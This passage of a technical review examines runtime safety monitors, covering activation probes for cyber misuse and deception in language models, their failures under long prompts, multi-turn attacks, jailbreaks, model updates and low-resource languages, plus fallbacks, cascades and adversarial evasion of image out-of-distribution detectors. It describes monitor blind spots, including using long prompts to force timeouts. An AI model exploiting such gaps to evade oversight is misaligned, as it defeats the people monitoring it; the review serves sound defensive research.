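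*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) found that jailbreaks and normal requests activate clearly different sets of neurons, and proposed using this difference to detect jailbreaks in real time, which would make coverage a novelty monitor. Ren and colleagues' result is a reason to test such a monitor on unusual but harmless requests.

### What an operational design domain provides

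An operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions outside the network instead of its neurons. The standard definition for automated driving, which *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) cites, includes limits on environment, geography and time of day, as well as traffic or road features that must be present or absent. Engineers can use these conditions to report where a monitor has been tested, for example that it caught a certain share of errors on motorways in dry daylight but hasn't been tested in snow.

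Testing is still incomplete with the list. Five conditions with four settings each give 1,024 combinations, and no list can include every driving situation. The tests should at least cover the essential scenarios in the original design. A shift can also occur inside the stated limits. In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector trained on summer images and then used on people in winter clothes.

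Experts usually write an operational design domain (ODD) early in development. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving it from recorded data, which can reveal dependencies that experts overlook. For instance, low sun might matter only when the vehicle drives towards it. But recordings only show the conditions a system has operated in, and it may not work well in all of them.

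An ODD also makes it slower and more costly to retrain a model when conditions drift. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is about railways, explains that engineers then have to revise the ODD as well.

### Can a general-purpose language model have one?

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, which dates from 2023, Khlaaf (2026) argues that general-purpose models need operational design domains (ODDs), because without one a model has too many possible applications for evaluators to assess its risks. Aviation authorities, for comparison, certify specific aircraft designs under specific requirements and have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle. Khlaaf therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model, organised by application, the people involved, how harm could arise, protected characteristics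 and the assets at stake.

An operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions a system is designed for, works well for a narrow application because a developer can state the limits, test inside them and reject everything else. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) describes a language model that reads a text about coin flips and works out the result. Its ODD allows at most two flips, so a text with three is outside it. Likewise, a cake recipe is outside the ODD of an assistant for internet connection problems.

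Operating limits are harder to set for a general-purpose chatbot because its provider often doesn't know what it will be used for. Khlaaf's categories help an assessor look for risks, but most of them don't set limits that software can check. For example, it is harder for software to detect that a conversation has moved from education into medicine than to measure whether an aircraft's roll exceeds 10 degrees.

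A developer's usage policy lists forbidden uses, and so defines what a misuse monitor should catch. It doesn't specify the conditions in which the monitor should work, as an operational design domain (ODD) does. A cooking question in Amharic complies with any reasonable policy, but the monitor's developers may never have tested the monitor in Amharic.

A general-purpose model therefore probably can't have an ODD in the full sense, but its monitor can have a list of tested conditions. The list can cover prompt length, number of turns, language, available tools and model version, all of which are measurable. It can be shorter for a narrow deployment if the application enforces the deployment's limits.

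### The Gemini experiments

Kramár and colleagues came close to such a list when they tested their probes for cyber misuse. They shared no prompts between training, validation and testing, and deliberately left some conditions out of the first two:

| Prompts | Used to train the probe | Used to set the threshold | Used to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless security questions | Yes | No | Yes |
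| Harmless security conversations over several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ordinary coding requests in very long prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks that develop over several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attacks in very long prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Short attacks with known jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |

Even the familiar categories changed somewhat. The ordinary prompts came from one Google product for training and from another for validation and testing. Those used for validation had nothing to do with coding, and those used for testing were all coding prompts. For the long attacks, the researchers placed a harmful request before, after or between whole code repositories. They made the jailbreaks by applying published techniques, such as adding a string of characters, to the short attacks.

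The next table shows the share of attacks each classifier missed, its false-alarm rate on long harmless prompts and the paper's weighted error over all the test sets:

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | False alarms on long prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
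| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 11.3% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

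A probe that takes the maximum of rolling means solved most of the problem with length. After training only on short prompts, it missed 3% of the long attacks, while the attention probe missed 88%. Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory. Length can also defeat a text monitor such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which missed 55% of the long attacks.

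Including a condition in the training data doesn't guarantee that a monitor will handle it well. The training data included some multi-turn attacks, but the maximum of rolling means still missed about a quarter of them, perhaps because an intention that emerges over several turns doesn't fit in a window of ten tokens. The moving average missed only 5%, but at its threshold it also flagged 75% of the harmless security conversations.

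Several probes missed fewer known jailbreaks than plain short attacks, even though no known jailbreaks were in the training data, possibly because the wording of a jailbreak itself looks suspicious. This didn't hold for every design. The mean probe missed 70% of the jailbreaks, and an earlier AlphaEvolve probe missed 42%.

Someone who compared only the weighted error would have chosen the attention probe (3.53%) over Flash-Lite (3.71%), even though the probe misses seven of every eight long attacks. Some test sets also seem to have been small, judging from the percentages, with only about 60 harmless multi-turn conversations, so small differences in the table mean little.

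These probes read only what users send. The researchers didn't test them on the model's answers, and none of their test sets isolates the effect of a change of language or a new version of the model.

### Training on text the model did not write

Developers would ideally train a probe for misbehaviour on examples of the monitored model misbehaving. They rarely have enough such examples, so they use text from people, other models or a script. Researchers call this substitute text off-policy data, and the model's own output on-policy data.

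*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested how well deception probes work when conditions change. The researchers trained the probes on Gemma 2 9B's activations for factual statements, each presented once with an instruction to pretend to be honest and once with an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The scripted answer began with the same words in both versions. They then tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own responses in richer situations. The choice of facts explained only 2.5% of the variation in the probes' performance, so collecting more kinds of facts would probably help little. The paper favours probes for particular kinds of deception over a single general one.

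Artificial text can still be useful. McKenzie and colleagues improved their high-stakes probes by adding the GPT-4o examples to real conversations, even when they had 256 real ones. These probes classify the stakes of a whole interaction, so the result may not apply to properties that appear only in the model's own behavior, such as deception.

Agent transcripts add tool results and many similar steps. Alfano and colleagues needed data from real deployments for their Iris Cyber Probe because probes trained only on an automated attack campaign did much worse on real deployments. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a probe trained on an agent's own steps to predict whether the agent's next reply will leak a secret. The researchers saved the prompts from each run and fed them through the open model again to obtain the activations. They also trained a simple word-based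 classifier on the same steps with the same labels. Without this comparison, a developer could mistake the benefit of training on agent data for the benefit of reading activations.

### Keeping a probe after the model changes

Developers often update a model after training its probes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), Duan trained linear probes for four properties on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, updated the models in up to twelve ways, and ran the unchanged probes on the new activations.

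Some updates were quantization, which stores or processes a model's numbers less precisely to save computation. Others were LoRA fine-tuning, which teaches the model new behaviour through a small set of additional weights. QLoRA does the same on a quantized model. The last two columns give shares of all combinations of model, property, layer, update and training sample:

| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
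|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three families | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1–3% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA merged into the model's weights | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The damage also depended on the property the probe detects. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of the cases for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusals. Even when AUROC falls only slightly, detection at a strict threshold can fall much more. For high-stakes probes, the median AUROC dropped by only 0.014, but the median detection rate at 1% false alarms dropped by almost 12 percentage points.

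Fine-tuning usually moves the information a probe uses without destroying it. Suppose harmful prompts produce activations (3, 0), harmless ones produce (−3, 0), and the probe has weights (1, 0). If fine-tuning rotates the activations to (0, 3) and (0, −3), the old probe scores both groups 0, even though the groups' activations are as far apart as before. In Duan's tests, new probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance.

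The repair doesn't need labels. Duan ran the same texts through the old and new models and fitted a matrix A that maps the new activations x back to the old ones. The old probe then takes A·x as its input instead of x. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by a lenient standard that required recovering only half of the lost performance. The probes for harmful requests and personal information, however, returned to about their original AUROC. The method requires the developer to keep the old model or its activations.

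*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports the same problem in models that are still in training. The probes' performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps, and a similar map restored it in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that fine-tuning a model to refuse requests damages ordinary probes much more than quantization does. Its probes were trained on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe ones that resemble them. Duan's refusal probes also used XSTest but were the most stable of the four kinds, so neither result is a reliable guide to which probes a developer should recheck. *Relative Representations* instead proposes probes that use an activation's similarity to the activations of fixed reference texts. On Qwen2.5-7B,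 these probes lost an average of only 0.1 to 1.2 points after updates.

Retraining a perception network also makes its monitor's record outdated. Engineers can rebuild that record by running the training images through the retrained network, since they already have the labels.

### Other languages

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained harmfulness probes on English prompts and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. In the easy test, the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions. In the hard test they came from XSTest and sounded like harmful requests. The table gives the AUROC for two models and a selection of the languages:

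| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, easy test | Qwen2.5-7B, hard test | Aya-Expanse-8B, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

An English probe appears to work in almost every language on the easy test, but on the hard test it is little better than guessing in Amharic. Balani and Panda attribute part of the decline to how little training text some languages have.

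Poor translation is another possible cause of the decline. The researchers translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese prompts matched nearly equally well, but between the two tests, AUROC on Qwen fell by 0.208 for Telugu, 0.039 for Arabic and 0.019 for Vietnamese. Translation quality therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole decline. The check is imperfect, though, because the hard test depends on fine differences in wording that a small translation model might lose.

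The number of tokens per word may also contribute, but it doesn't explain the pattern by itself. Qwen uses about five tokens per English word for both Hindi and Amharic, but only Amharic collapsed. Nine languages are too few to separate these causes.

Training a probe on more languages may not be enough to improve its performance across languages. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) describes retraining a harmfulness probe on ten languages, with 6,000 examples in each. On the paper's cross-lingual test, the mean AUROC across four models fell by 0.006. AUROC rose for one model and fell for the other three.

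### Testing each shift separately

Perception monitors have the same weakness. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021), Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues tested three monitors on 79 datasets that contained new classes, noise, severe image faults, gradual changes or adversarial attacks. They concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one. Their conclusion covers only three early designs, but *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) compared about 40 methods for detecting unfamiliar images on four benchmarks and found that none was consistently best. The ranking could change considerably from one dataset to another.

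Developers of language models also need to test a monitor on each named shift, because a good average reveals little about its performance on any one of them. In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues recommend the same for perception, with tests that include every threat a safety analysis has identified. The shifts themselves differ, because fog and sensor noise have no close counterpart in a chat, where a shift might instead be a user switching to Swahili.

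Most of the studies on language models change only one condition at a time, so they don't show how monitors perform when several change together. Dang and colleagues also tested one threat at a time, because they thought a perception network was unlikely to face several at once. That assumption is weaker for language models, since a user can hold a long conversation in Amharic with a model that its developer fine-tuned last week. Six conditions with two settings each give 64 combinations.

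## What should happen when a monitor raises an alarm?

An alarm prevents harm only if a person or system acts on it in time. Yet Ferreira and colleagues found in their survey that most studies of perception monitors end with the alarm. Whether a monitor is worth having can depend on the response. The simulated car that Guerin and colleagues tested lost 80% of its driving time because a single alarm ended the drive. If the car had slowed down and checked again, the same alarms would probably have reduced its driving time much less.

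### Fallbacks in vehicles and robots

The Simplex architecture combines a capable but unverified controller, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. Suppose a warehouse robot's simple controller only brakes, and can stop the robot within 2 metres. The capable controller may drive while the nearest obstacle is more than 2 metres plus a safety margin away. When the robot reaches that distance, the switch gives control to the simple controller. Safety then depends only on the switch and the simple controller, so engineers don't have to prove anything about the capable one. In the neural Simplex architecture, the capable controller is a neural network.

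The arrangement is harder to use when the network detects obstacles instead of steering. The switch and the brake both depend on the distance to the obstacle, and if the camera network supplies that distance, one error can make both of them fail. A laser scanner could measure the distance independently, but Ferreira and colleagues point out that it can't distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle. A car should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow slightly for a vehicle, so a fallback that relies on the laser would have to stop for every obstacle.

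Some responses try to correct the network's answer. Software can remove haze or noise from the image and run the network again. The system can also use a backup sensor or examine part of the scene at higher resolution. If the network can't distinguish between "car" and "truck", the system can report "vehicle" instead.

Each repair works only for certain causes of an alarm. A second camera helps if the first is broken, but not if the network fails to recognise a pedestrian in winter clothes. No repair can produce the right label for an object whose class the network never learned. A box monitor's alarm doesn't identify the cause, so on its own it justifies only a response that is safe whatever the cause. Engineers can also store the flagged images, label them and retrain the network, which helps later versions but not the vehicle that raised the alarm.

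### How much warning each response needs

When no repair is available, vehicles that rely on cameras usually brake or return control to a driver. The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v(t₁ + t₂) + v² / 2a

where v is its speed, t₁ the time the monitor takes to raise the alarm, t₂ the delay before braking starts and a the deceleration. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) and its monitor waits for three frames, or 0.3 seconds. The delays and decelerations in the table are assumptions:

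| Response | Delay after the alarm | Deceleration | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard at once | 0 s | 8 m/s² | 65 m |
| Check a backup sensor, then brake hard | 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 80 m |
| Slow down gently to a stop | 0 s | 3 m/s² | 159 m |
| Alert the driver, who then brakes hard | 5 s | 8 m/s² | 215 m |

Handing control to the driver requires the most warning, so Ferreira and colleagues call a handover hazardous when the situation demands a fast reaction. In the case Salvi and colleagues analysed, the crash came 1.4 seconds after the detections began to fail, so a driver who needed five seconds couldn't have prevented it. The person taking over must also understand the alarm. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning in aviation, EASA recommends short explanations when time is critical, because people may be unable to absorb long ones.

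Braking hard needs the least warning, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. Pulling over would be safer, although the car would have to find the hard shoulder, possibly using the same network that has just failed.

An aircraft on final approach can't stop. The runway detector of Dario and colleagues is meant to work from 3 to 0.08 nautical miles from the runway, or from about 79 seconds to 2 seconds away at 70 metres a second. The monitor of Valentin and colleagues discards the network's position estimate when it finds too few runway features. Far from the runway, losing one estimate matters little, because the next image may be better and the crew has time to use other instruments. Two seconds away, an alarm comes too late for most responses. The crew would need it while they can still comfortably break off the landing and climb away. Doing so uses fuel and sends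 the aircraft back into traffic, so frequent false alarms could themselves reduce safety.

### Responses for a language model

A language model can usually pause safely between two tokens, whereas a moving car has no equivalent safe state. The exception is an agent in the middle of a task. If it has shut down a company's server to install an update, halting the agent leaves the server down.

The developer can block a reply when the text itself would do the harm. With an agent, it is often better to intervene just before a tool call, because the system can hold back a command to delete files but may not be able to undo it. Asking the user for confirmation helps when the user is honest and the agent has misunderstood or has obeyed an instruction hidden in a web page. It doesn't prevent misuse, because a malicious user will confirm. The developer can also pass the case to a stronger monitor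 or a human reviewer, or take action against the account.

These responses need different amounts of evidence. Let p be the probability that an alarm is true, H the harm that the response prevents if it is, and C the cost of the response to a harmless user. Acting is worthwhile if pH > (1 − p)C, which means

p > C / (C + H)

Suppose each response would prevent harm worth 100 units. The costs are invented too:

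| Response | Cost to a harmless user | Share of alarms that must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for a second check | 1 | 1% |
| Block the reply | 5 | 5% |
| Suspend the account | 100 | 50% |

In the earlier example of a million conversations, about 7% of the alarms were true at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Given these harms from false alarms and missed cases, that percentage is high enough to justify blocking a reply but far too low to justify suspending an account.

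Flags in several conversations can justify stronger action than a flag in one, but they are less reliable evidence for some users than for others. Suppose a developer reviews any account with at least three flagged conversations out of ten. If false alarms were independent and occurred in 0.1% of conversations, the developer would review about one in eight million harmless accounts. At 3.6%, the rate Alfano and colleagues measured on one set of cybersecurity conversations, the developer would review about one in 200. People who work in security may well ask similar questions each time, which would make their false alarms correlated and the real share higher.

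### Cascades

A second check on every conversation would be expensive, so developers use cascades. A cheap monitor screens everything and a costlier one examines only the uncertain cases. Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a language-model classifier that reads the text. The cascade has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, and works as follows for a probe score s:

- if s ≤ τ₁, treat the prompt as harmless
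- if τ₁ < s < τ₂, ask the language-model classifier and accept its verdict
- if s ≥ τ₂, treat the prompt as harmful

The simplest choice is to set the two thresholds at equal distances above and below the one the probe would use alone. If that is 0, the cascade might pass on every prompt that scores between −1 and 1. Choosing the two separately is better when one kind of error is worse than the other. With thresholds of −0.5 and 3, for example, flagging a prompt takes much stronger evidence than clearing it.

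Kramár and colleagues found that passing about 8% of cases from a probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either alone. They also report that a cascade with Flash can achieve a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the inference cost. The two figures probably describe different settings, because using Flash to check 8% of prompts, if they were of average length, would cost about one-twelfth as much as using it to check them all.

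A cascade can outperform the better of its two monitors because they make different mistakes. Flash missed fewer of the attacks that developed over several turns than the probe did, but more of the known jailbreaks. Beyond the best setting, passing more cases to Flash raised the error again, presumably because Flash's verdict then replaced the probe's in cases where the probe was more reliable.

The evidence for the lower cost is stronger than the evidence for the lower error. The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings, so the cascade may not be more accurate than Flash. The researchers also chose the best setting from the test results, which slightly favours the cascade, although they consider this harmless because they varied only one parameter. A more expensive classifier is not always a better second stage. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than Flash in that role at every cost, even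 though the cost estimate left out Pro's reasoning tokens.

The 8% also applies to a test collection with many attacks and harmless security questions, and live traffic could produce a different share. To see what it would mean in practice, take a million conversations of which 100 are harmful. Assume that the probe passes on 80,000, and that the classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The split in the first three rows is also invented:

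| Step | Harmful (of 100) | Harmless (of 999,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe clears | 10 | 919,940 |
| Probe passes on | 60 | 79,940 |
| Probe flags directly | 30 | 20 |
| Classifier flags, from those passed on | 54 | 799 |

The cascade catches 84 harmful conversations and raises 819 false alarms. At three minutes each, people would need about 45 hours to review all 903 alarms. Reviewing the 80,000 uncertain conversations without the classifier would take them 4,000 hours. Of the 16 harmful conversations that the cascade misses, ten never reach the classifier, so improving the classifier would not help catch them. To catch them, the developer would have to lower τ₁, which sends more harmless conversations to the second stage.

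In Anthropic's two-stage system, by contrast, the probe never refuses a request by itself, however high its score.

### Stopping the next token or running alongside

A developer also has to decide whether the model should wait for the probe. In Khatri's Undercurrent library, a probe is inline if the model waits for it, and asynchronous if it runs alongside the model and receives copies of the activations through a queue.

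Inline probes delay each token by roughly the time needed to copy and score one activation vector, multiplied by the number of vectors they read per token. Khatri measured this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on a laptop processor. A small neural-network probe took about 0.16 milliseconds per vector, so reading eight vectors added 1.28 milliseconds to each token, or 2.7% of the model's usual 47 milliseconds. If a faster system produced a token every 10 milliseconds, the same work would add 13%. In a demonstration with an insulting prompt, a simple inline probe stopped the model after one of its 20 allowed tokens.

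On a busy server, at least one extra token gets through after an alarm, and a few more under heavy load, because serving software such as vLLM processes many users' requests together in one batch and checks for cancelled requests only between steps. If the server pauses to wait for a slow probe, every user in the batch waits too.

An asynchronous probe avoids the wait but lets more text through. If the model writes 50 tokens a second and the probe is half a second behind, the user sees 25 more tokens before the alarm. That may not matter for a chat that a reviewer will read later, but half a second can be enough for an agent to send an email. One compromise is to run the probe alongside the text and make only tool calls wait for its result.

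If the probe is too slow, its queue fills up and the developer has to choose between discarding activations and slowing text generation. Khatri tested both options with a probe that took about twice as long per token as the model. When the library discarded activations that didn't fit in the queue, generation kept its speed but the probe processed only about half of the 1,008 activations. When generation waited for space in the queue, the probe processed all of them but throughput fell by 53%. If the library discards the newest activations, the probe can miss harm that appears only at the end of the response.

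### When the probe itself fails

A probe can crash or take too long, so the system needs a rule for what to do without its result. The system can fail open, which lets the response continue unchecked, or fail closed, which stops it. Khatri's library lets developers set a time limit and choose either rule. He considers failing open suitable for quality monitors and failing closed for safety checks where unchecked text is worse than an incomplete answer.

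If the probe times out on 0.1% of a million conversations, failing closed would stop 1,000 of them, nearly all harmless. That is more than the 819 false alarms in the cascade example. Failing open would let all 1,000 through unchecked. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, there is only about a 10% chance that any of those 1,000 are harmful. But that estimate assumes that timeouts are unrelated to harm. If very long prompts cause timeouts, an attacker who discovers this can use long prompts to bypass the monitor.

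Repeated failures need a separate rule. By default, Khatri's library returns the probe to a mode without a time limit and logs a warning after five consecutive timeouts or errors. A developer could also send the affected conversations to a text monitor, which is slower but doesn't depend on the probe. Neither rule may be safe for a vehicle, because failing closed can mean stopping in traffic.

### What aviation and automotive guidance requires

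EASA's concept paper covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. It describes its objectives as a first usable set and not as definitive guidance. A developer who follows them builds a system that can check three things during operation:

- whether the inputs stay within the operational design domain, in both range and distribution
- whether the outputs stay within the specified limits of performance
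- whether the confidence in the outputs stays at the specified level

The system also has to record the results. Crews need procedures for responding to those results, and they need to learn of unsafe conditions early enough to correct them. When something fails, the system should diagnose the failure, propose a solution and help the user carry it out. The developer sets the numerical limits for these objectives.

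If a network's behaviour remains too hard to explain or verify, EASA adds another layer of protection. A monitor checks the output, and when it finds a problem, the system switches off the machine-learning part and recovers through a traditional backup. The safety assessment may also require the backup to be independent. Two components that each fail in one landing out of 1,000 would fail together in only one out of a million if their failures were independent, but could fail together in as many as one out of 1,000 if fog made both fail.

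EASA's objectives for monitoring inputs, outputs and confidence don't require a monitor that reads activations. Valentin and colleagues base that requirement on other objectives, in the part on human factors, that concern the system's "situation representation". Their interpretation is reasonable, but EASA also uses the term there to mean agreement between the system's picture of events and the crew's. Engineers could test that agreement without looking inside the network.

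EASA is turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. It published a proposed third version of the concept paper in June 2026. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explains that a person placed "in the loop" also needs a workable role, which includes training, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover.

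For cars, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though no part is broken, for instance when a camera system misreads a scene. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, addresses AI in safety-related systems of mass-produced vehicles. A draft dated August 2024 has a chapter on measures during operation, including technical safety measures, data collection in the field, and retraining followed by renewed approval. An annex gives non-binding advice on redundancy, out-of-distribution data and monitoring of the surroundings. According to the trade publication All About Industries, the evidence expected under the specification includes runtime safeguards, operational monitoring, test results and datasets.

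Developers of language models have published a different kind of rule, which determines when a model needs stronger safeguards. Kramár and colleagues quote one from Anthropic, under which a model crosses the company's ASL-3 threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a threshold depends on what the model can do and doesn't specify how a probe should perform or what should happen if the probe fails.

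The published limits for probes, such as Google's weighting of errors and Anthropic's cap on refusals, are mostly the developers' own choices. Khatri advises never using a probe as the only safety control, which resembles EASA's call for a backup, but developers who use his library can ignore his advice.

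## Do monitors hold up against deliberate evasion?

Most of the tests described so far used failures that nobody had designed to evade the monitor. Someone trying to evade it will look for the cases it misses, and may need to find only one. A monitor that misses 5% of ordinary failures could therefore miss nearly all the deliberate ones.

### Testing against an informed attacker

Researchers test how well detectors for image classifiers resist evasion by simulating an attacker, who slightly changes each unfamiliar image to try to make the detector rate it as familiar. They then recompute the AUROC on the altered images. The result depends on how good the attacker is, because a weak one can miss changes that would have fooled the detector.

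Some early results were too favourable for this reason. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that their standard search alone would have greatly overstated the robustness of some methods. They added further tests, but warn that even their final figures may overstate the robustness of some methods. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, retested two published defences with better-adapted attacks and found both much weaker than earlier tests had suggested.

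A fair test therefore assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. That assumption is also realistic, since Google and Anthropic have both published the general designs of their probes.

Ordinary detectors still do very badly in such tests. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, allowed each pixel value to change by about 3% of its range. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of softmax confidence fell to 0.04, which means that altered unfamiliar images were almost always scored as more familiar than ordinary ones. The AUROC of a distance method that uses the network's internal features fell to 0.18, so reading internal state does not protect a detector by itself.

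The paper's own detector, ROSS, scores 25 noisy copies of each image. It uses the median score and gives extra credit to images whose scores vary little, because the scores of unfamiliar images tend to vary more. ROSS raised the two AUROCs to 0.53 and 0.59, which is a large improvement but still close to guessing. In this comparison the attack targeted the underlying score, not the complete ROSS score, so the simulated attacker was only partly informed. (An appendix discusses attacks adapted to ROSS itself.)

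Stoica and colleagues also tested the opposite attack, which makes ordinary images look unfamiliar. An attacker who can set off false alarms can stop a car that brakes at every alarm.

### A bound that holds for every small change

Certified detection uses a calculation that covers all bad changes to an input, instead of searching for them. Bitterwolf and colleagues' method, GOOD, uses interval bound propagation to keep the network's confidence low around unfamiliar images, so that a monitor can reject them. Cheng used the same technique to prevent false alarms near the training data.

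Let f_k(x) be the score that the network gives class k before the softmax, and let every pixel change by at most ε (epsilon). The calculation produces a number u_kl that the difference f_k − f_l can't exceed under any such change. The highest class probability, Conf, then satisfies

max Conf(x′) ≤ max over k of [ 1 / Σ_l exp(−u_kl) ], for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where u_kk = 0. With ten classes, if no class's score can exceed another's by more than 1, the confidence is at most 1 / (1 + 9e⁻¹) = 0.23. If the limit on the difference is 5, the bound is 0.94 and rules out very little. Training on a large collection of unfamiliar images pushes these limits down. In one example, the paper guarantees that a network trained on CIFAR-10 gives a picture of a chimpanzee a confidence below 22.7%, however the pixels change within a limit of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Complete uncertainty would be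 10%.

On CIFAR-10, the version of GOOD that Bitterwolf and colleagues preferred classified 90.1% of the test images correctly, the same as an ordinary network of similar design. But that design had to be fairly shallow, because the bounds become loose in deep networks, and deeper networks reach about 95%.

Meinke and colleagues avoided this cost by leaving the classifier alone and adding a small second network. It estimates the probability p(in|x) that an image belongs to the familiar distribution. Their combined system, ProoD, gives class y the probability

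p(y|x) = p(y|x, in) · p(in|x) + (1/K)(1 − p(in|x))

where K is the number of classes. If the second network considers an image unfamiliar, all the classes get nearly equal probabilities. The classifier's own probability p(y|x, in) can't exceed 1, so

max Conf(x′) ≤ 1/K + ((K − 1)/K) · max p(in|x′)

Only the small network's estimate needs a bound. With ten classes, if that estimate can't exceed 0.2 near an image, the confidence there is at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, whatever the large classifier outputs.

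The table shows the 2021 paper's results for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and given pictures of house numbers, with a pixel limit of 0.01. Outlier exposure trains a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar images, and ACET does the same with altered images.

| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC without attack | AUROC under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.938 | 0.003 | 0 |
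| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 0.973 | 0.000 | 0 |
| ACET | 93.4% | 0.993 | 0.046 | 0 |
| GOOD | 87.4% | 0.908 | 0.768 | 0.434 |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |

The true worst case lies between the values in the last two columns. For ProoD, these are nearly equal, so a better attack could lower its AUROC only slightly. For GOOD, the worst case could be anywhere from 0.434 to 0.768. ProoD barely reduces accuracy, but its guaranteed AUROC is only just above the 0.5 that random scores would give.

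The guarantee is weaker still once an operator chooses a threshold. In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) set thresholds that rejected 5% of ordinary images. Under the same pixel limit, the bounds meant that up to 72% of unfamiliar images could get past GOOD, and all of them could get past ProoD. Meinke and colleagues concede that they know of no method that gives a useful bound of this kind.

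The 2023 paper also offers a different certificate that works for any classifier without special training. It averages the classifier's predictions over 10,000 noisy copies of an image and covers changes up to a limit on their total size across the whole image. The certificate applies only to the averaged classifier and holds with high probability, not certainty. The paper's own system, DISTRO, reached a guaranteed AUROC of 0.89 with this method. However, Franco and colleagues gave a score of zero to every image they couldn't certify. Zero is the best possible score for an unfamiliar image, so the 0.89 may partly reflect images for which they had proved nothing.

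All these certificates cover small changes to an image's pixels. Someone who alters a real object in front of a car can change many pixels by a large amount, and none of these certificates covers such a change.

### From pixels to words

An image certificate can cover every small change with a range of pixel values because those values vary continuously. It also relies on an image still showing the same thing after its pixels change by 1%. Text does not vary continuously, and a small change to it can change its meaning.

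The smallest possible edit to a text replaces, adds or removes one token, and that may be enough to change what a request means. "How do I delete my files?" and "How do I delete her files?" differ by one word, but only the second suggests harm. A translation can keep the whole meaning while changing every word. A limit on the number of edits would therefore include requests that a monitor should judge differently and exclude most of the ways to make the same request.

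A developer could instead certify a list of permitted word substitutions. A 20-word request with four synonyms for each word has 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion. Interval bounds could cover them all at once by taking, for each word, the range of numbers that its synonyms produce. But these ranges would also contain many combinations that don't correspond to any word, and the bounds would widen from layer to layer. This widening restricted GOOD to shallow networks, and language models have dozens of layers. Even a tight bound would cover only requests with the same sentence structure.

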